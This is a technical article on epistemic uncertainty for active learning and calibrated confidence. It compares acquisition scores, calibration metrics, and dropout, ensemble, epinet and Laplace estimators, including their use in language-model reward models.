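# Epistemic uncertainty for choosing training data and for calibrated confidence

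## Using one uncertainty estimate to choose data and to state confidence

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome or the label, and more data would not reduce it. Machine-learning researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty for two main purposes. One is active learning, where they use the estimate to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, so that the model learns from fewer labels. The other is stating confidence, where the estimate helps to set the probability given with an answer, so that a user knows how far to trust the answer.

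Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, epistemic networks and Laplace approximations are four common ways to estimate uncertainty. Each replaces a single prediction with a spread of predictions, which can be used both to choose examples to label and to state confidence. But an estimate can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, because a labelling rule only has to rank the right examples first, whereas a user who reads "80%" needs the number itself to be right.

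### The active-learning loop

Most active learning is pool-based, meaning a developer starts with a few labelled examples and a large, fixed pool of unlabelled ones, then works in a loop.

1. Train the model on the labels collected so far.
2. Score every input in the pool with an acquisition function, the rule that turns the model's predictions into a priority for labelling.
3. Send the highest-scoring input, or a batch of them, to the annotators.
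4. Add the new labels to the training set and retrain.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) divides the same cycle into selecting a query, acquiring its label and updating the model. The natural baseline is a model trained on the same number of labels for randomly chosen inputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a method by its loss on held-out data as labels accumulate, so the better method reaches a given loss with fewer labels.

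The original loop labels one input at a time, but retraining a deep network after each label takes too long. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual shortcut, which is to select the *b* highest-scoring inputs as a batch. But these inputs may be near-copies of one another. Avoiding that requires joint predictions, which are probability distributions over the labels of several inputs at once.

### Ignorance and noise

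*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Of two houses with the same price and area, one may sell within the month and the other may not. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more data with only those two features would not remove it. If the training data include hardly any very expensive houses, the model's uncertainty about a mansion is largely epistemic, and more data on such houses would reduce it.

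The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. Adding each house's location as a third column explains much of the apparent noise. The distinction also depends on the choice of model. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves some error however much data is collected. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Position* (2025), describe one school that counts this error as aleatoric, because no model of that class can remove it, and another that does not, because a better model could. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats the distinction as relative to the model class. Heiss and colleagues think the inconsistency disappears once models are flexible enough to fit nearly any function. This is a fair reply for large neural networks but a weaker one for small models.

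*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a different objection that bears more directly on active learning. Some ignorance remains no matter how much data comes from the distribution on which the model will run, but one sample from elsewhere can remove it. If the whole pool comes from that distribution, no acquisition function can find the label that would help. Whether more data could remove ignorance therefore always depends on the source of the data.

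### Four scores for a candidate example

A deep ensemble is the easiest estimator to picture. Its members are *M* networks, trained separately on the same task, and each gives its own probabilities for the possible classes. Write $p_m(c \mid x)$ for the probability that member *m* gives to class *c* on input *x*, and $\bar p(c \mid x)$ for the average over members. Four acquisition functions that Osband and colleagues compare then take these forms:

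- Entropy: $H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p(c \mid x)\,\log \bar p(c \mid x)$. It is highest when the average prediction spreads evenly over the classes.
- Margin: $\bar p(c_2 \mid x) - \bar p(c_1 \mid x)$, where $c_1$ is the most probable class and $c_2$ the runner-up. The score is at most zero, and it reaches zero at a tie.
- Ensemble variance: $\sum_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(p_m(c \mid x) - \bar p(c \mid x)\right)^2$, the spread of the members around their average.
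- BALD: $H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$, the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' entropies.

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, a name that comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They began with another quantity: how much the entropy of the model's parameters $\theta$ should fall, on average, once the label *y* is known. Computing this directly takes a fresh update of the model for every candidate and every possible label, and the quantity is poorly defined when a model has infinitely many parameters. But the expected fall is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric. With *D* for the data so far,

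$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid y, x, D] \;=\; H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only the entropies of labels under the current model. Replacing the average over $\theta$ with an average over ensemble members gives the formula in the list. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that practitioners also use the score with networks that do not update by Bayes' rule.

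A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose there are two classes and two inputs, and the ensemble's average probability for the first class is 0.5 on both inputs. On one input every member gives 0.5, while on the other half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9.

| Members' probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Variance | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
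| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The average prediction has entropy log 2, or 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A member that gives 0.1 or 0.9 has entropy 0.325, so the BALD score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. When every member gives 0.5, both entropies are 0.693 and the score is zero.

Heiss and colleagues compare the two situations to a panel of doctors. In one, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis; in the other, the doctors make contradictory diagnoses. More evidence may well resolve the contradiction, but when every doctor is unsure, that may be the best anyone can do. Entropy and margin depend only on the average prediction, so they give both inputs the same priority. Selecting data by either measure can therefore use up a labelling budget on inputs whose labels are essentially random. Houlsby and colleagues describe toy demonstrations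 in which selection by entropy keeps returning to the decision boundary or to noisy regions.

### Measures of calibration and of ranking

Predictive calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) writes this condition for a yes-or-no outcome *Y* as $P(Y=1 \mid h(X)=p) = p$ for every *p*, where $h(X)$ is the probability the model reports.

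The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures departures from this. It sorts *N* predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

The binning introduces a small bias, though under mild conditions the figure converges on the true calibration error as bins and samples grow.

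Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each prediction by the probability it assigned to the true outcome: $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \bar p(y_n \mid x_n)$. Lower is better. A probability of 40% for the true outcome adds 0.92 nats to the sum and a probability of 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Unlike ECE, NLL is also lower when a model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

Two further measures use only the order of the values. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two quantities, such as an uncertainty score and the model's error. It ranges from −1 when the orders are opposite to 1 when they are the same. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits outcomes that are either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one,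 with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

Calibration and ranking come apart easily. Imagine a language model that answers 400 questions in four groups of 100 and gets 20, 40, 60 and 80 of them right. Here are three ways to attach confidence to its answers, with AUROC measuring how well low confidence picks out the errors:

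| Stated confidence in the four groups | ECE | AUROC for errors | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% (the true rates) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 50% for every answer (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4%, 16%, 36%, 64% (the true rates squared) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A forecast that gives every answer the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers. Squaring the true rates preserves their order, so the AUROC is as high as any score for these groups could reach, but the stated confidence is 20 points too low on average. The squared rates have the worst NLL, so anyone using NLL to choose between them and the base rate would discard the forecast that can help find errors.

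Prediction intervals, which give a range for a numerical outcome, behave the same way. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) observe in *CLEAR* that intervals can contain the true outcome in exactly the promised share of cases without adapting to the input at all.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

So far, "calibrated" has referred to predictive calibration. It can also mean that an estimate's epistemic scale is correct, so that the absolute size of the estimated epistemic uncertainty matches the model's actual epistemic uncertainty. A model can have one property without the other.

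Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use an X-ray example to show that a model can be calibrated without distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a patient will need a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty is all aleatoric. Or the scan may clearly show whether the fracture needs a cast, but the model can't tell, in which case the uncertainty is all epistemic. In both cases, the model is calibrated in the predictive sense if half of all the scans that get this prediction end in casts.

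The ensemble above makes the same point in numbers. Pull the members that gave 0.1 and 0.9 halfway towards their average, to 0.3 and 0.7. The average stays at 0.5, so ECE and NLL do not move. Variance falls from 0.32 to 0.08 and BALD from 0.37 to 0.08. If real ignorance matched the original spread, the new estimate is several times too small, and no test of the averaged probabilities could reveal it. (Do this to every input and the ranking by variance stays as it was, since every variance shrinks by the same factor of four.)

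Hoarau proposes a stricter test, "epistemic calibration", which groups inputs by the whole distribution of members' predictions and checks whether the average prediction in each group matches the observed frequency. This catches cases where two groups have the same average prediction but err in opposite directions. The test still checks averages, though. If every spread shrank by the same factor around an unchanged average, the groups would stay the same, so a model that passed before would still pass.

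Collecting more than one label per example helps more than improving the uncertainty formula. Ahdritz and colleagues show that with one label per scan, the two X-ray scenarios produce the same half-and-half mix of labels. Two independent opinions per scan distinguish the scenarios, because truly ambiguous scans give all four pairs of opinions equally often, while clear-cut scans give only matching pairs. This method works when several annotators can judge the same item or a large model can supply repeated labels for a smaller one, but not for outcomes that happen once per patient. Most datasets have a single label per example, so a good ECE on them doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty is scaled correctly.

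### Error and label value

"Ranks examples well" is also ambiguous. An uncertainty score can rank examples by the model's current error, which matters to a user deciding whether to trust an answer, or by label value, meaning how much labelling an example would improve the model on the cases that matter. A photograph too blurred for anyone to identify ranks high on error but has almost no label value. A clear photograph of a kind of bird absent from the training data may rank high on both, but its label value is low if nobody will ask the model about birds.

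Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model has to predict a function on the interval from 0 to 1, and assumes that the function's values at distant points are almost unrelated. Suppose the model collects observations at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, the BALD score of this set of observations goes to infinity, because each one adds information about the function somewhere, but the information they carry about the interval from 0 to 1 goes to zero. The problem also appeared in a less extreme form in one of their experiments, where accuracy under BALD got worse as the pool grew, because a bigger pool holds more obscure inputs for BALD to pick.

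Error is easy to measure with a labelled test set. Measuring a label's value properly requires retraining the model with the example and seeing what changes. This takes a lot of compute, which makes ranking by error an attractive substitute.

An uncertainty score with the wrong scale can still choose training data well, so a score's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how well it chooses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) compares BALD with the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring, using models simple enough for exact calculation. With few training examples, BALD was often a poor estimate of this fall because the model simulated its own future data badly. Entropy tended to be a better estimate, but BALD selected better data in active-learning experiments. The paper attributes this to the short horizons of active learning and to BALD more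 closely tracking how much the next label would reveal about the parameters. It does not claim that the result holds in every setting.

Azizi and colleagues go further and write that in active learning "only the ranking of uncertainty matters". When a rule selects the highest-scoring examples, a distortion that preserves the order of the scores does not change which examples are selected. But the errors of real networks may not preserve that order. Heiss and colleagues stress that a network can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, which may change the selection. For large models, evidence is needed on whether the estimators that save the most labels are the ones that best rank candidates by label value, and on whether correcting predictive calibration or epistemic scale, without altering that ranking, changes the number of labels saved.

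## How dropout, ensembles, epistemic networks and Laplace approximations estimate uncertainty

BALD and ensemble variance both need several plausible predictions for the same input. In principle, Bayes' rule supplies them. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ before training, and combines it with the data *D* to give a posterior, the distribution over weights after training. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

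$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the predictions inside the integral. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, because the posterior has a huge number of dimensions and its normalising constant has no closed form (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*). All four estimators replace the posterior with something easier to compute.

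Comparing the replacements is easier on a problem with a known answer. Suppose a model estimates a number $\theta$ from *n* measurements, each with noise of variance 1, and the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, which falls from 1 with no data to 0.091 after ten measurements and 0.0099 after a hundred.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it switches off each unit in a layer with probability *p*, the dropout rate. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each input through the network several times with a new random mask for each run, and treats the results as if they were draws from the posterior.

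Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified using dropout to estimate uncertainty by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. The method needs only one training run and no extra parameters, but each dropout mask requires a full pass through the network. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, used ten passes per input on language models of up to 14 billion parameters. Peak memory was the same as for a single model because the passes ran one after another, but prediction took much longer.

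The dropout rate and the size of the weights together set the scale of the uncertainty. Suppose the masks act on features $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that feed a linear output with weights $w_i$, with the usual rescaling that keeps the average output unchanged. The variance of the output is then

$$u(x)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i} w_i^2 z_i^2.$$

Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by nine if the weights stay the same. The formula does not include the number of training examples.

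In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband objected that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, states the objection as a lemma. If someone copies every training example a thousand times, the average loss for any given weights stays the same, so training ends at the same weights and the dropout masks produce the same spread. Exact Bayesian inference would count the copies as a thousand times more evidence and shrink the spread.

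The one-number problem shows how large the error can be. With dropout on the single weight $\theta$, the expected loss on a measurement *y* is $(y-\theta)^2 + \theta^2\,p/(1-p)$. Training therefore ends at $\theta = (1-p)\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average measurement, and the predictions have variance $p(1-p)\bar y^2$. For $p = 0.1$ and $\bar y = 1$, the variance is 0.09, which happens to be almost exactly right after ten measurements but is 90,000 times too large after a million. If the measurements average zero, the variance is zero even after a single measurement.

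Osband and his co-authors concede that their lemma is "somewhat contrived". It is also more relevant to the scale of epistemic uncertainty than to how inputs rank by it. Copying the whole dataset doesn't change the relative coverage of different inputs, so even the exact posterior would probably rank them much as before. A different limitation of dropout does affect ranking. In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, no dropout distribution can produce low uncertainty in two well-separated regions and higher uncertainty in the gap between them. An acquisition function might therefore pass over the gap, where labels could be especially useful. The proof covers only these shallow networks, so it suggests a possible problem for language models but doesn't establish one.

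Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, reply to the first objection by blaming the fixed rate. When *p* can't change, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and a network with tiny weights can't fit the data. They therefore learn a separate rate for each layer. Up to constants, training minimises

$$\text{average training loss} + \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\lVert W\rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\right],$$

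summed over layers, where *N* is the number of examples, *W* the layer's weights, *K* the number of units subject to dropout, *l* a constant from the prior, and $H(p)$ the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the last term pushes the rate up, and pushes harder in wide layers. Dividing by *N* weakens the push as data accumulate, and in the limit the rate goes to zero. An on-or-off mask has no useful gradient with respect to *p*, so the method uses a smooth approximation whose values lie mostly near 0 and 1.

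Gal and colleagues tested the method on points from the line $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned dropout rates went from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. So the spread responds to data once the rate can change, but it is less clear whether it shrinks by the right amount. Exact inference would cut the variance about a thousandfold over that range, whereas lowering the dropout rate *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the factor $p/(1-p)$ only fourfold in any one layer. Osband and his co-authors also point out that the method has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

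In active learning, the dataset grows every round, so a dropout rate that suits the first hundred labels is likely to be too high for ten thousand. Searching for a new rate each round means training many more models.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces random masks with *K* separately trained networks. For a numerical output, the prediction and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation over members:

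$$r(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_k(x), \qquad u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}\bigl(r_k(x) - r(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

An ensemble of *K* networks takes about *K* times as much computation to train and run as one network, and about *K* times as much storage. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that the computation required often limits ensembles to ten members or fewer.

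The simplest way to make ensemble members differ is to train each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The members then tend to agree where they have all fitted the same labels and to extrapolate differently elsewhere. How much they differ depends on the architecture, the initialisation and the optimiser, none of which represents a considered belief about how uncertain the model should be.

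Bootstrapping varies the training data between ensemble members. Each member trains on *n* examples drawn with replacement from the original *n*, which leaves out about 37% of the originals on average. Predictions that depend on a few labels will then vary between members. But resampling can't create variation that the data lack. If every reward so far has been zero, every resampled dataset contains only zeros, and the members may all learn to predict zero, even for inputs the data never covered.

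Developers can also penalise each member for moving away from its own starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}}\rVert^2$ for a member with *d* weights. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the initial diversity but makes each member fit the training data somewhat less well.

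For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that an ensemble can match the exact posterior. Each member needs its own random noise added to the labels and its own "anchor", a set of weights drawn from the prior. It then fits the noisy labels while paying a penalty for distance from its anchor. Leaving out either ingredient in the one-number problem shows what each contributes to the variance:

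| Measurements | Exact posterior (noise and anchors) | Random anchors only | Label noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0083 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |

In the last column, the penalty pulls every member towards zero. The spread comes from the anchors when data are scarce and from the label noise when data are plentiful. An ensemble that relies only on different starting weights is closest to the "anchors only" column, where the variance is a hundred times too small after a hundred measurements. Ordinary training may underestimate the variance even more, since it usually has no penalty to keep members near their starting points.

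*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that estimated epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large networks, sometimes even with little training data, when it should have been high. The linear case gives no reason to expect this. The collapse occurred with both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout in experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10.

### Fixed random prior networks

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer propose another way to keep an ensemble diverse. They give each member a second network with random weights that training never changes, and add the two outputs:

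$$g_k(x) = f_{\theta_k}(x) + \beta\, p_k(x).$$

Here $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the fixed "prior network", and $\beta$ is the prior scale. Training fits the sum to the labels. Suppose the label at some input is 1, and the scaled prior networks of two members give +2 and −3 there. With enough labels nearby, the trainable networks learn −1 and +4, so both members predict 1. Far from the data, training does not force the trainable networks to cancel the priors, so the members still disagree.

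Pulling weights towards random anchors and adding random prior functions are equivalent in the linear case, but they behaved very differently in neural networks. The same paper compared them on a reinforcement-learning task. The agent must move right *N* times to get a reward, gets a small penalty for each move on the way, and gets no reward for any other sequence. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. Ensembles of 20 members with added prior networks learned the task in time that grew roughly as $N^3$, for *N* up to 60. Pulling the weights towards their starting values gave little or no benefit.

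The paper's suggested explanation is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes more sense to impose a prior on the outputs. It adds that the starting weights also affect how well the optimiser works, and with a separate prior network they no longer need to provide diversity as well.

The user must still choose $\beta$. The training loss is of little help, because the trainable network can cancel a prior of almost any reasonable size at the training points. Away from the data, a larger $\beta$ produces more disagreement.

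### Epistemic networks and the epinet

An epistemic network has an extra input, the epistemic index $\xi$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For an input $x$, the network outputs $f_\theta(x, \xi)$, and variation in this output as $\xi$ changes represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of *K* models is an epistemic network in which $\xi$ is the number of a model, chosen uniformly from 1 to *K*.

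Keeping the same index across several inputs gives a joint prediction:

$$P(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\,p(y_1 \mid x_1, \xi)\; p(y_2 \mid x_2, \xi)\,\bigr].$$

Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. If every index gives each label a 50% probability, one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. If half of the indices predict "rabbit" with certainty and the rest predict "duck" with certainty, the first label determines the second.

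The epinet implements this idea without training many large networks. It is a small network that takes features $z(x)$ from a base model, often the last hidden layer, together with an index drawn from a standard normal distribution. The full output has three parts:

$$f_\theta(x, \xi) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base model}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{L}_\eta\bigl(\mathrm{sg}[z(x)],\, \xi\bigr)}_{\text{trainable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{P}\bigl(\mathrm{sg}[z(x)],\, \xi\bigr)}_{\text{fixed random prior}}.$$

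The "stop gradient" operator sg makes the optimiser treat the features as constants, so fitting the epinet doesn't alter them. The trainable part starts near zero, so the fixed prior supplies almost all of the initial variation. Training then draws random indices and adjusts the trainable part so that the sum fits the labels for each index. As in an ensemble with prior networks, the variation disappears where data are plentiful and remains elsewhere. Unlike an ensemble, which has separate weights for each member, the epinet uses the same small network for every value of $\xi$.

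At prediction time, the base model runs once and the epinet runs once for each sampled index. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues attached an epinet with 50 hidden units and a 30-dimensional index to a frozen image classifier. The whole model made better joint predictions than a 100-member ensemble, although it had fewer parameters than two ensemble members together. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images.

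The theoretical support is narrower than these results. The paper proves that a linear epinet, trained on linear data with suitable noise added to the labels, approaches the exact posterior as the dimension of the index grows. It calls this result a "sanity check". No comparable proof covers a nonlinear epinet on a large model, and the designer still has to choose the form and size of the prior network.

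### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and asks how far its weights could move before the fit got noticeably worse. Let $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ be the weights with the highest posterior probability (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori). Close to that point, the negative log posterior is roughly a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

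where *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives at the bottom of the bowl. This is the shape of a normal distribution with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. A steep direction means that the data determine that combination of weights closely, and a shallow direction means that many values fit almost as well. In the one-number problem, $H = n + 1$, so the method gives the exact answer.

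A real network's loss has more than one minimum. A Laplace approximation describes the posterior only near one of them, so it misses other solutions that fit the data equally well, whereas separately trained ensemble members can reach different solutions. Even near a single solution, the true posterior may be far from the Gaussian that the approximation assumes.

The Hessian is too large to compute in full. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. A Kronecker factorisation approximates that matrix by combining two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, with 33.6 million entries in total.

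A last-layer Laplace approximation saves more by treating only the final layer as uncertain. Qchohi and Rossi use this version with a Kronecker-factored Hessian: they train the network as usual, fit the Gaussian to the final layer afterwards, and average predictions over weights drawn from it. If the final layer gives a single number $\theta^\top z$, no sampling is needed, because the standard deviation of the output is simply

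$$u(x) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is one way to include earlier layers. This common method for fine-tuning large models keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. At rank 8, the layer described above needs 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) describes Laplace-LoRA, which fits the Gaussian only to the weights in $B$ and $A$.

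The matrix *A* has only 32,768 weights, but the Kronecker factor for its inputs is 4,096 by 4,096, which is 512 times as many entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore compresses the factors further by keeping only their most important directions. It also has to backpropagate through the model at prediction time to build the covariance. In a later benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. But Laplace-LoRA adds no trained parameters, while a method that learns a variance for each weight in *A* trains about 40% more parameters than LoRA alone.

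The Laplace approximation adds the prior precision $\lambda$, which is one over the prior variance, to every diagonal entry of *H*, so the variance in a direction with no data is $1/\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ increases uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs but has little effect on familiar ones, so changing it can alter how inputs rank by uncertainty.

Suppose a linear head has two features, and the training data have added 99 to the first diagonal entry of *H* and nothing to the second. Input A has features (15, 0), an extreme value of a familiar feature, while input B has features (0, 1) and is entirely new.

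| Prior precision | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 10 | B |

Unlike multiplying every *u* by a constant, retuning the prior precision to improve calibration can therefore change which examples people label.

### Cheap versions for language models

Full ensembles of large language models take too much compute for most purposes, so researchers usually keep one pretrained model, the backbone, and represent uncertainty in only a small part of the system. Several of these methods come from work on reward models. In a reward model, the backbone turns a prompt and response into a vector *z*, the embedding, and a final component, the head, turns *z* into a reward *r*. The probability that people prefer response *y* to response *y′* is then $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

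The simplest version is an ensemble of heads, each a small network on the same embedding. The spread of their rewards can be misleading, because preference data determine only the differences between rewards. If one head scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 101 and 100, the heads agree about which response is better and by how much, but the standard deviation of each response's reward is about 71. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the rewards centred on zero. Another solution is to measure disagreement about the preference probability, because any constant that a head adds to both rewards cancels out.

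Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use the second approach with a 9-billion-parameter model. Their reward model has one main head, 100 small trainable heads and 100 fixed prior networks. For each index from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of one trainable head and its prior network to the main head's reward. Index 0 gives the main head's reward alone. The extra heads and prior networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Only the main head's updates change the backbone.

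A LoRA ensemble gives each member its own adapters throughout the model and its own linear head. Members can therefore build different embeddings, though each needs a separate pass through the model. However, LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$, so every member begins with the same backbone. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights then pulls all the backbones towards the same function, and only the randomly initialised heads are pulled towards different weights. This is one reason a LoRA ensemble may be less diverse than you would expect from its number of members, and later studies measure the loss of diversity directly.

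Dropout before the final layer is cheaper, since the model computes the embeddings once and then applies many masks to them. The version in *RewardUQ* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward head. The reward comes from how much more probable the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ makes a response than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did:

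$$r = \lambda\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + c(x).$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt *x*, so it cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. Each dropout mask changes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and therefore the reward. The dropout rate still sets the scale of this variation, and Osband's objection still applies if the rate stays fixed.

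The last version is the Bayesian linear head, a last-layer Laplace approximation for preference data. Its reward is $\theta^\top z$ and its uncertainty is $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, with

$$H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison *i*. The weight $w_i$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at the predicted difference in reward. It is 0.25 when the predicted rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, because we learn little about the exact size of the difference from the outcome of a one-sided comparison.

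*RewardUQ* follows earlier work and drops the weights. They depend on $\theta$, so keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum after every update, whereas the unweighted sum only needs one new term per comparison. But dropping them counts each comparison as at least four times the evidence it provides, so *u* is at most half its proper size wherever data are plentiful. It also makes *u* independent of the labels, so with a fixed backbone, a label that contradicts the model reduces *u* by exactly as much as one that confirms it. The resulting *u* measures how unfamiliar an embedding is. It may still rank candidates well, but it is a weak basis for stating confidence.

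| Version | Source of variation | Backbone passes per response | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Weights of the heads | 1 | Uncertainty in the backbone |
| LoRA ensemble | Adapters and heads | One per member | Uncertainty in the pretrained weights beyond low-rank changes |
| Dropout before the final layer | Masks on the embedding | 1, plus 1 for the original model | Uncertainty in earlier layers |
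| Bayesian linear head | Gaussian over the head's weights | 1 | Uncertainty in the backbone and nonlinear effects of the embedding |

The most serious omission is uncertainty about the shared backbone. If the backbone gives two responses the same embedding, every head gives them the same reward, so adding heads can't produce disagreement about which is better. For example, a backbone might map a correct proof and a subtly flawed one to almost the same vector. The model could learn a great deal from that comparison, but each head will give the two proofs almost the same reward, so an acquisition function based on disagreement will skip it.

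*RewardUQ* provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Methods with a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and DPO with dropout, which both adapt the backbone during training. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work. The ImageNet epinet partly addressed the problem by giving some of its fixed prior networks the image itself as input, so two images with identical features could still receive different amounts of uncertainty.

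The names of the four estimators overlap. Osband and colleagues prove that any Bayesian neural network, a class in which they include dropout and ensembles, can be written as an epistemic network. The network's index is the random mask in dropout and the random draw from the Gaussian in a Laplace approximation. Asghari and colleagues call their reward model an epistemic network, but its uncertainty comes from an ensemble of heads with randomised prior functions. The BERT model that Osband and colleagues fine-tuned with an epinet is also an epistemic network, but all of its variation comes from a single small network. A reported advantage of "epistemic networks" over "ensembles" may therefore come from comparing two kinds of ensemble, and may depend more on the prior networks or the number of heads than on the type of estimator.

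## What selection rules require of an uncertainty estimate

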